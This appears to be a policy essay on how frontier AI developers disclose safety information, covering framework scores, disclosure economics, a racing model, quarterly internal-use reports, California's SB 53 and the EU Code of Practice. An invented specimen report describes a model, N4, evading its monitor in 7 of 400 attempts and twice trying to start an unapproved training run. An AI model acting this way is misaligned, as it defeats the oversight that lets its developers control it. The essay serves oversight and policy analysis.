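Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. For each area, one researcher assigned the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency. The table shows the results for five of the twelve developers, the median, and the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

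| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practice | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

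The gap between the median and the best practice is widest in governance, which includes openness to outsiders, audits, and board oversight. Companies could therefore improve most in this area, and they could do so by copying one another, without a scientific breakthrough. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users can bypass them, and none committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

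The scores rate what companies promise, so a company can score well by committing to an audit and then hiring a weak auditor, or score badly while doing careful work it never describes. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. The totals are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so the comparison with what other AI companies already do is more damning than the distance from 100%.

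The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly by checking whether each company has disclosed 100 items about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the 18-point drop since 2024 occurred because the researchers replaced many of the items and scored some secretive companies for the first time, so it doesn't show how much any one company's disclosure changed.

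The index measures openness about matters such as training data, computing power and use after release, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe or even that its maker has tested it for catastrophic risks. IBM's score may also reflect its incentives. It has less to lose by publishing because its models are not among the most capable, and more to gain because it sells them to businesses that want documentation.

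### Why companies don't tell all

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies can be expected to disclose everything even if no law requires it, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number and can prove it or say nothing, but it can't lie. It wants readers to rate the model as highly as possible.

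If every company stayed silent, readers would assume each one had the average number, 50. Any company above 50 would then gain by proving its number. Once those companies have done so, readers know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 50, and assume 25. Companies above 25 then disclose too, which lowers the assumption to 12.5, and so on until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing. Readers therefore treat silence as the worst possible news, and no company can benefit from it.

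Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that a cost of disclosure stops this process partway. If proof costs 15 points' worth of value, a company on the borderline, at *t*, does equally well by disclosing, which yields *t* − 15, and by staying silent, which yields the silent group's average, *t*/2. Setting these equal gives *t* = 30. Companies above 30 disclose, those below stay silent, and readers value the silent companies at 15. A company at 20 is safer than readers suppose, but proving it would leave the company with 5 instead of 15. The borderline is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 no company discloses.

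For a frontier developer, the drawbacks of disclosure include helping rivals, legal exposure and the use of scarce staff time. A law that fines companies for not disclosing can raise the share that disclose. Reducing the drawbacks also works, for instance with a standard format that lawyers approve once.

AI safety departs from the model more fundamentally, because a company can't prove its number. No existing test shows that an AI system will behave well in situations nobody has tried. A developer whose system deserves a 25 can publish much the same reassuring paragraph as one whose system deserves an 80, and will publish it rather than say nothing, so readers learn little from either paragraph. Penalties for false statements help only when someone can prove a statement false, which is difficult for one like "we assess the risk as low".

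Readers also may not know whether the company has a number, a problem Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there is an even chance that a company never ran the test, and that proving a result costs nothing. Silent companies then include both untested ones, which average 50, and ones hiding a bad result. In the same 0-to-100 example, companies disclose only scores above about 41, and readers assume that silent companies average about 41, much higher than before. Transformer notes that for weeks after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had done any safety testing. This doubt protects companies with bad results and rewards those that avoid running the test.

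The model also assumes that everyone ranks results from good to bad in the same way. A sharp rise in hacking ability may be good news to an investor and bad news to a regulator, so the company can't please both by revealing it. And the model assumes that readers can tell when a company is withholding something, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell this about Model 2 until August.

Even when silence is obvious, people are less suspicious of it than the theory requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who then guessed it. The informed players did better when the guess was high, and they hid low numbers. Many guessers overestimated the hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. The public rarely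 gets such feedback about AI models, since it may take years to learn what a company left out.

### Anthropic's proposal for compulsory disclosure

Anthropic has argued against relying on voluntary publication. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), it proposed rules for only the largest developers, with suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. One reason it gave was that companies could otherwise withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful.

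Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require each company to publish its safety framework, name an executive responsible for it and certify that it was complying. The company would also publish a system card whenever it deployed a new model or added a substantial new ability to an existing one. It could redact confidential business information, as well as other material on much the same grounds as California's law later allowed, if it briefly explained the redactions. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations after giving the company 30 days to correct them.

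These rules would address some of the economic reasons not to publish. A missing card would be conspicuous, and a company that published would no longer be giving rivals the kind of information they withheld about their own models. The rules would do little to help outsiders verify what a company published, because the company would still do all the writing, testing and certifying itself. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and models that act against their makers' and users' intentions, which leaves out people using a model to hack. The duty to publish a card begins at deployment, so a model like Model 2 could have remained undisclosed. Anthropic's later risk reports go further than the law it asked for. California enacted its own publication duties within three months.

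### What ordinary readers understand

Hardly anyone has tested whether the public understands system cards or risk reports, or trusts a company more after reading them. The closest evidence is about privacy policies and terms of service. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service giving the company their first-born child. The students had little reason to read carefully, so the result may understate how much a worried citizen would take in. Even so, few customers probably read a 200-page system card before using a chatbot.

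Readers can also misunderstand short summaries that describe risk in words. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the UN climate panel's reports containing phrases such as "very unlikely", which the panel defines numerically. The volunteers placed the probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel meant, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. Readers could easily differ over Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" too, with some taking it as a serious warning and others as a sign that all is well.

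Researchers could run a useful, inexpensive experiment by giving people the four-page summary of the Mythos 5.1 card and asking whether the model can help make a known weapon, who ran the tests, and what would change their minds about using it. If most people answered incorrectly, the summary would need rewriting, even if experts thought well of the other 200 pages.

Most people depend on journalists and a few persistent readers to learn what companies disclose, and this works unevenly. The Next Web observed that most coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, which seemed less serious to the publication than the failure of the biological weapons filters.

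### Too long, too selective, too promotional

Mowshowitz, who reads these documents more closely than almost anyone outside the companies, found the August report "a rough one to fully get through". Length can hide a bad result as well as a redaction can, but shortening the reports would remove the detail that lets experts object. Mowshowitz had expected little from the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it didn't have to. Developers could instead list changes at the front of each document and move repeated material to a permanent page, much as Mowshowitz covers only what is new in each system card.

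The charge of selective reporting is harder to answer, since only insiders know what is missing. In August, Anthropic tried an unusual check. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review described the chapter it covered as largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it rated among the most informative about alignment, and argued that an abstracted version could have been public. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said that two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, according to The Next Web. The incident remained redacted. A review by the developer's own model is weak evidence that nothing else is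 missing, but readers did learn from it about a gap they could not have judged for themselves.

Companies can also be selective about which risks they cover. Mowshowitz thought it odd that the report's main threats did not include hacking. He understands why Anthropic might not consider hacking catastrophic enough on its own, but doesn't think a company can leave it out in practice. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected more strongly to Anthropic's assessment of its latest model. He accepted its judgement on biological weapons, but asked what test result would have changed it. He rejected its decision that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research, citing a METR estimate from days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly three times. Speeding up research is not the same as speeding up progress in models' abilities,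 so the estimate doesn't settle the matter. But it does show how close to the threshold Anthropic may be, and why deciding whether a model has reached it should not depend on the company's judgement alone.

Promotion is easiest to see in launch material. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two solved problems in black-hole physics and a price list before its section on safety. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) offers "an honest accounting" and moves quickly to Ebola, prenatal care and a worker in Colombia who found time to cook with their mother. Advertising is acceptable if readers can recognize it, but they may not recognize it in a warning. A warning can also promote a model, because one too dangerous for general release sounds impressive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges this suspicion in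 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He links to the August risk report as part of the company's effort to inform the public, which he says it has kept up "even when this gets us accused of hype".

Critics also complain that companies weaken commitments they have advertised. Stelling and colleagues found several such changes, some without a clear justification. Anthropic's earlier frameworks gave many readers the impression that it would unilaterally stop developing models if its safeguards fell short. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the 2026 rewrite concedes that the company was responsible for that impression, but points out that the old text had always allowed it to revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The reply is accurate, but it supports the critics' advice to read the exceptions first.

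## Reporting progress on unreleased models

OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish most of their safety findings when they launch a product. If a model never goes on sale, the public may never get a system card for it, even if it does much of the company's work. When a model does go on sale, its card arrives after weeks or months of internal use. By then the model could have corrupted its successor's training data, or a thief could have copied its weights.

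### Release dates or a fixed schedule

The easiest way to get more information from AI companies is to ask for a longer system card. Staff already test models before release, readers know where to find the results, and a company that wants to sell a model has a strong reason to finish the card.

That eagerness also causes trouble. Launches are hurried and complicated, so when a document is required for a launch, managers want it finished on time even if the work suffers. Safety researchers lose days they could have spent on better tests. A rule tied to release also encourages people to think a model is harmless until customers can use it. If most of the danger comes from models working inside the company, a check just before release comes too late.

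A quarterly report would cover models whether or not the company sold them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months, which would have spanned two such reports. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for only six weeks before the company announced it, so a quarterly report would have had about an even chance of coming out in that time. A schedule matters most for a model with no planned release, such as Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in a periodic risk report.

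A company that reports on a schedule can start using a dangerous model the day after a report comes out. Until the next report, readers have to judge that model by evidence about an older one. This is reasonable while progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin, for instance if they would still be adequate for the models the company expects to have in six months. It is no longer reasonable if the company starts making as much progress in a quarter as it used to make in a year.

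If lawmakers instead required a report before any internal use, they would bring the launch-day rush into everyday research. Companies retrain their internal systems so often that they would struggle to say which version needed a new report. They would also strongly oppose revealing products months early. Requiring companies to publish more before release, however, gives them more reason to keep a model to themselves instead of selling it.

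Charnock and colleagues propose that a company report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changes significantly. They take one possible test of significance from Delaney and colleagues, who would require an update whenever a change undermines the company's published argument that its models are safe. If little changed in a quarter, the company might need to write only a page reaffirming the old argument. It would still have to report any new kind of sensitive work it gave a model, even if it thought the old argument covered it. Combining a fixed schedule with updates for significant changes seems better than either rule alone, though it relies on the company to notice a significant change and admit to it.

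### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues set out four categories of information that companies should report. The table lists some of their questions, with the benefits, risks and audiences they suggest.

| Category | Sample questions | Benefit | Risk | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is the internal model related to those on sale? How does it score on tests of AI research? What share of the computing power for running models internally does it use? | Outsiders can see how fast the company is progressing and which dangers to expect | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Summaries for the public, some after a short delay; detailed computing figures for regulators, or for reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement |
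| Usage | What work does the model do? How long does it run without human direction? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? | Outsiders can judge how far an error could spread | Rivals learn about working methods; low oversight looks bad | Broad kinds of work for the public; specific pipelines and degree of autonomy for reviewers and regulators |
| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are in place? How has the company tried to break them? How does the model score on tests of misalignment? | Experts can find weaknesses, and others gain some assurance | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn how to evade the safeguards | An outline for the public; security details for reviewers and regulators |
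| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? What will staff do if the model behaves worryingly? | Outsiders can judge whether the company is in control of its own systems | Weak procedures embarrass the company, or give rivals an excuse for their own | A summary for the public; details of access and audits for reviewers and regulators |

The capability questions will probably become outdated first. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts on AI research tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests long software jobs. They acknowledge that the best models may be approaching the ceiling on both, and a test that every new model passes can't measure the next jump in capability. For example, a plain statement that an internal model is far better than the public one at hacking would stay useful for longer.

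That statement is one of four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would prioritise if companies won't make them all. The others are the safeguards in place, the worrying behaviours staff watch for and how they would respond, and the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. The review figure may be the most valuable because it is a number readers can track across reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide it at minimal cost. They suggest that a later version could also track the defects reviewers find, though that data might belong in private summaries to regulators because it could reveal gaps in oversight.

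Within the third category, they separate alignment methods from safeguards. A description of how a company trains a model to behave well generally won't reveal a specific vulnerability, but a description of its monitoring system might. Separating the two is more practical than treating all "safety techniques" alike, and it still lets companies publish a good deal.

As with total research transparency, a company that must publish unflattering findings about its own governance may stop looking for them. Letting reviewers keep the findings confidential would reduce the embarrassment, but a regulator who saw them could still object. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, since California's law requires them to publish a framework that investigators can later compare with what happened. This seems optimistic, because a written record helps only if the truth comes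 out some other way, and outsiders have few chances to discover it when a model is used only internally.

### A specimen report

A short quarterly report might look like the one below. The company, Northfield AI, its model N4 and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Public version (invented) | Added for the government and outside reviewers (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Staff have used one unreleased model, N4, since July 9. It completes 62% of our multi-day research tasks, compared with 41% for our best public model. It is much better at finding software flaws. | Results for each task. N4 takes 38% of the computing power we use to run models internally. |
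| Usage | N4 writes code, generates training data and runs safety tests, typically for up to six hours without direction. | The longest run without direction lasted 71 hours. A list of the training systems N4 can change. |
| Human review | Experts reviewed 34% of 3,000 changes to our training code, compared with 58% of 1,000 last quarter. | The median review took four minutes. |
| Safety mitigations | A second model monitors every session. When we told N4 to evade the monitor, it succeeded in 7 of 400 attempts. | How it succeeded, and which gaps remain open. |
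| Governance | 410 employees have access. N4 may not start a large training run without approval from two people. It tried twice, and our controls stopped it both times. | Logs of both attempts. |
| Outside checks | None this quarter. | None this quarter. |

The review figures show why a report should give totals as well as percentages. Experts looked at 1,020 changes, up from 580, so Northfield could truthfully announce that human review had nearly doubled. But the number of changes that no expert saw rose almost fivefold, from 420 to 1,980. A regulator who received the confidential addition would also learn that half the reviews took four minutes or less, and might reasonably ask what an expert can find in that time.

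### What Anthropic and OpenAI have revealed

No company publishes exactly this, but some have released parts of it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives unusually detailed figures on how much of the company's own work its Claude models do.

| Figure | What Anthropic measured | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | Share of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026 that Claude wrote | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
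| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day in spring 2026, compared with 2024 | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity |
| 4 times | Median estimate by 130 research staff in March 2026 of their output with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI | Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower |
| 52 times | Average speed-up Mythos Preview achieved when asked to make the training code for a small AI model run faster | Depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with |
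| 64% | Cases where Mythos Preview suggested a better next research step than the human researcher had taken | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone off course |

The 52-fold figure is the easiest to misread. Anthropic warns against treating it as the speed-up in real training, and recommends comparing it with other results on the same task. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve 4 times. These comparisons are good evidence that models have become much better at optimising code toward a fixed goal.

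A model's ability to choose the next research step is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the human choice only about 20% of the time. The models improved on this measure, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

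Of the four categories, the essay covers capabilities and usage in much more detail than oversight. Claude now reviews proposed code changes before they are merged, and Anthropic says this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human review has become a bottleneck, but the essay doesn't give the share of changes that people still review. That share would have been more useful than the line count for judging the danger from internal models.

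Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published the essay as it prepared to go public. That gave the company a commercial motive to make the figures impressive. The essay's caveats and footnotes partly offset this, but headlines tend to omit them.

OpenAI has also described how its researchers use coding agents, in a piece that the programmer Willison (2026) discussed on his blog. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

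Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, so they could independently confirm much of what OpenAI's model had done and find mistakes. They could not have checked Anthropic's count of merged lines this way. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is still extraordinary for problems of this kind, but without knowing the total, a reader might have supposed that the model solved most of what it tried.

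The manuscripts are excellent evidence of the model's mathematical ability, but readers could not learn from them whether it was also helping to build its successor, what permissions it had inside OpenAI, or how it behaved when nobody was checking.

### From productivity to forecasts

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the contributing forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

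If the estimate is right, this is a strong argument for disclosure, because such a warning gives governments time to prepare. But a forecast based on one laboratory's speed-up can change a lot if that number changes slightly. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly 3. At those rates, research that would have taken four years at the old pace would take about 2.1 and 1.3 years respectively, before allowing for further acceleration. With better data from several companies, forecasters could narrow the range and find out whether Anthropic was typical.

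Productivity figures are also a poor guide to the speed of a whole project. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work eight times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that used to take 100 days now takes 30, with 10 for the accelerated part and 20 for the rest, so the project runs about 3.3 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would run only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites it to explain why human review has become a bottleneck. The remaining 20% may also include waiting for computing power, which faster coding does not provide.

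The figures also don't settle whether AI research will become self-reinforcing. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see today's use of AI in research as the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while others see ordinary tools in a process that people still run. Both groups can accept every number in Anthropic's essay, because they disagree about whether models will learn to choose research problems well and whether each improvement will make the next one easier. A series of quarterly reports would help with both questions more than any single figure, because it would show whether the human share of the work was still shrinking.

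### When knowing a rival's lead adds danger

Rivals read these disclosures too. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple mathematical model to show how knowing one another's capabilities could make developers less careful.

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The safety level is the chance that the team's AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". Teams with zero enmity don't mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 consider losing as bad as a disaster.

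Now suppose that everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning in that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*. The follower therefore holds back only if

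(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so its safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ / *e*.

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth more to the follower than the 0.25 it would get by losing, so it would take the risk. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose full safety and still win. The follower would have to drop below 0.4 to overtake it, and would rather accept the 0.5 it gets by losing safely.

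The leader therefore cuts corners when it learns that the race is close, and can slow down when it learns that it has a long lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more information generally increases the danger. The clearest support in their model comes from comparing openness with complete ignorance, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities and so can't tell whether they need to hurry. But frontier developers constantly test their AI models, so complete ignorance isn't an option and they can choose only whether to tell others what they know.

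In the model, whether disclosing capabilities is safer than keeping them secret depends partly on how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. In one example, two teams have enmity of 0.5, and each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the average chance of avoiding disaster is about 44%. If both capabilities are public, it rises to about 58%, because a leader with a comfortable margin knows it can cut fewer corners and stay ahead. If capabilities instead range from 0 to 2, which makes skill matter more, the chance is about 81% with private knowledge and 77% with public knowledge, so secrecy is slightly safer.

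The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies have so far released one system after another, and a company that falls behind in spring can catch up by autumn. Developers therefore have less reason to risk everything to finish first, unless they believe that the first to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently. Some may believe this, and the model applies best to them.

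The model also assumes that every gain in safety slows a team by the same amount, but some safety work, such as making an AI system follow instructions reliably, also improves the product. On the other hand, the teams in the model judge the danger correctly. Real developers who underestimate it would be more reckless than the formula predicts.

The model's most important omission for disclosure is that it leaves out everyone outside the race. It has no regulator or public that could insist on a minimum level of safety, so information about capabilities can only help rivals react to each other. If a government used the same information to enforce a minimum, openness could make the race safer. The model also doesn't consider that teams could verify one another's precautions and agree to keep them high. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT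 and Columbia suggesting that rival AI firms could slow down together if they had trust and transparency. Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its June essay, in which the company says it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The company also acknowledges in the essay that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Under the racing model, the case for keeping exact computing shares confidential therefore also applies to other current measures of who is ahead, such as research speed-ups. The racing model gives companies little reason to hide an AI model's safeguards or the share of its work that people review, since rivals would learn much less from these about how fast they needed to move.

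### Proposals for compulsory reports

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), is an early proposal for reporting on unreleased models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it in October 2024, after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill they had disagreed about. They agreed that the public could not sensibly debate AI policy without knowing what companies were building.

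Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that a developer tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, without revealing how it achieved the capability. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, along with their arguments that the models are safe, redacted where necessary. The fourth measure was legal protection for whistleblowers. California's 2025 law ties its public reports to model releases, so requiring notice when a capability is first observed would still go further.

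To reduce the risk to companies, the government's AI Safety Institute could pass on the notice without naming the company, but this would offer less protection than it might seem. Only a handful of companies could have produced the capability, and each rival would know that it hadn't. In the terms of the racing model, each would still learn that it was behind another company.

Both have since commented on weaknesses in transparency rules. Kokotajlo tentatively endorsed the RISE Act, a US Senate bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits in return for disclosure, but he had three reservations, according to VentureBeat. A company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret, it might redact too much, and the 30 days it would have to disclose after a release could be too long in a crisis. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional,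 objects that nothing in the law checks whether laboratories follow their own published plans. It compares this to making Walmart publish its income when no auditors exist.

More recent proposals focus on AI's role in AI research and differ on who should see the information companies disclose. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, asks companies to share information about trends and risks publicly. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a framework requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Companies would give most of this information to the government in confidence.

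ARI had already described such a system in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI has automated their research. ARI modelled both kinds of report on those that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

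The filings would rely on measures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. The companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, would only supplement them. This makes sense because an auditor can compare a computing share with a data centre's records but can't check a researcher's impression of being four times as productive.

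ARI also defines meaningful human oversight. People must be able to intervene before a model's work enters the wider research process, and must actually do so. The volume and speed of the work must leave them time to assess each action. They need enough information to judge whether the system is safe, and the review rules must keep material decisions under human control. The oversight described in the invented Northfield report would probably fail on volume and speed, because the experts never saw two-thirds of the changes and spent four minutes or less on half of those they reviewed.

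The public would receive summaries limited to safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual government report combining the companies' data. ARI reasons that this material is less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The division fits the racing model well, but a year is too long to wait for the combined figures. In eleven months, the speed-up that models achieved on Anthropic's code-optimisation test rose from 3-fold to 52-fold. A combined report published each quarter, with a delay of a few months, would still hide which company was ahead.

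Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for correcting their own errors in good faith or for a truthful disclosure alone. That should make them more willing to report a fall in human review. The four-day notice is harder to enforce because regulators would have to define a "material" change. They could start with a numerical trigger, such as a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of computing power used for autonomous research. This trigger would be crude, and companies might stay just below it, but any that crossed it would find it harder to argue that they hadn't noticed the change.

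## Confidential reports to regulators

ARI's quarterly filing is only a proposal, but California has required a rougher version of it since January 1, 2026. Under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, the largest developers must regularly send officials a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. European Union officials can go further by demanding documents and testing models themselves.

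### One report in California

Suppose Northfield AI, the invented company with the unreleased model N4, used 8 × 10²⁵ computing operations for N4's original training and another 4 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts both stages, so it covers N4, whose total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. If Northfield and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, Northfield is a "large frontier developer" and has the full set of duties. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would be exempt from most of them, which is odd because all of its models would be internal.

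*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, requires Northfield to publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it secures unreleased model weights, and what it does about the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. Northfield must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

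Northfield doesn't have to publish a report on N4 itself while the model stays inside the company. It must publish one when it makes N4 available to a third party, though lending the model to outside testers doesn't count. At release, a system card can serve as the report if it also says how much outside evaluators were involved.

Every three months, Northfield must send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", unless it chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying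 out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The law doesn't list what a summary must contain. Northfield could describe N4's 71-hour run without direction and its two attempts to start a large training run, or it could write that it had assessed internal use and judged the risk low. The clause covers "any" assessment but doesn't require a new assessment each quarter, so the duty to assess comes mainly from whatever Northfield promised in its own framework.

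Inside the Office of Emergency Services, only people with a specific need to know may read the summary. It is exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain it with a records request. Lawmakers wrote in the bill that releasing these documents might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to protect some passages, but the exemption covers the whole summary, including any part that would be harmless to publish.

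The state has limited options after reading the summary. The law requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not the internal-use summaries. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. The clause that allows this does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear with whom officials may share them. SB 53 also gives the office no power to demand the assessment behind a summary, test N4 or order Northfield to stop using it.

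The Attorney General can sue if Northfield fails to send a summary, makes a materially misleading statement or breaks its own framework. Lawmakers lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The European model report

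The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Most of these developers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that gives signatories a simpler way to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

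Under the Code, a developer writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer should also give the office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. This report covers the model, how people will use it, why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would make that judgement invalid. It also includes test results, any reports by outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did. The developer can redact the report only where national security law requires it, and generally has to update it at least every six months for its most capable models.

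An official in Brussels therefore receives far more information than one in Sacramento. The public may get less than in California, because the Code asks companies to publish summaries of the framework and the report only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European duties also apply mainly when a company puts a model on the market. If only Northfield's staff used N4, the company might never have to send Brussels a Model Report on it, while California would still expect a summary every quarter.

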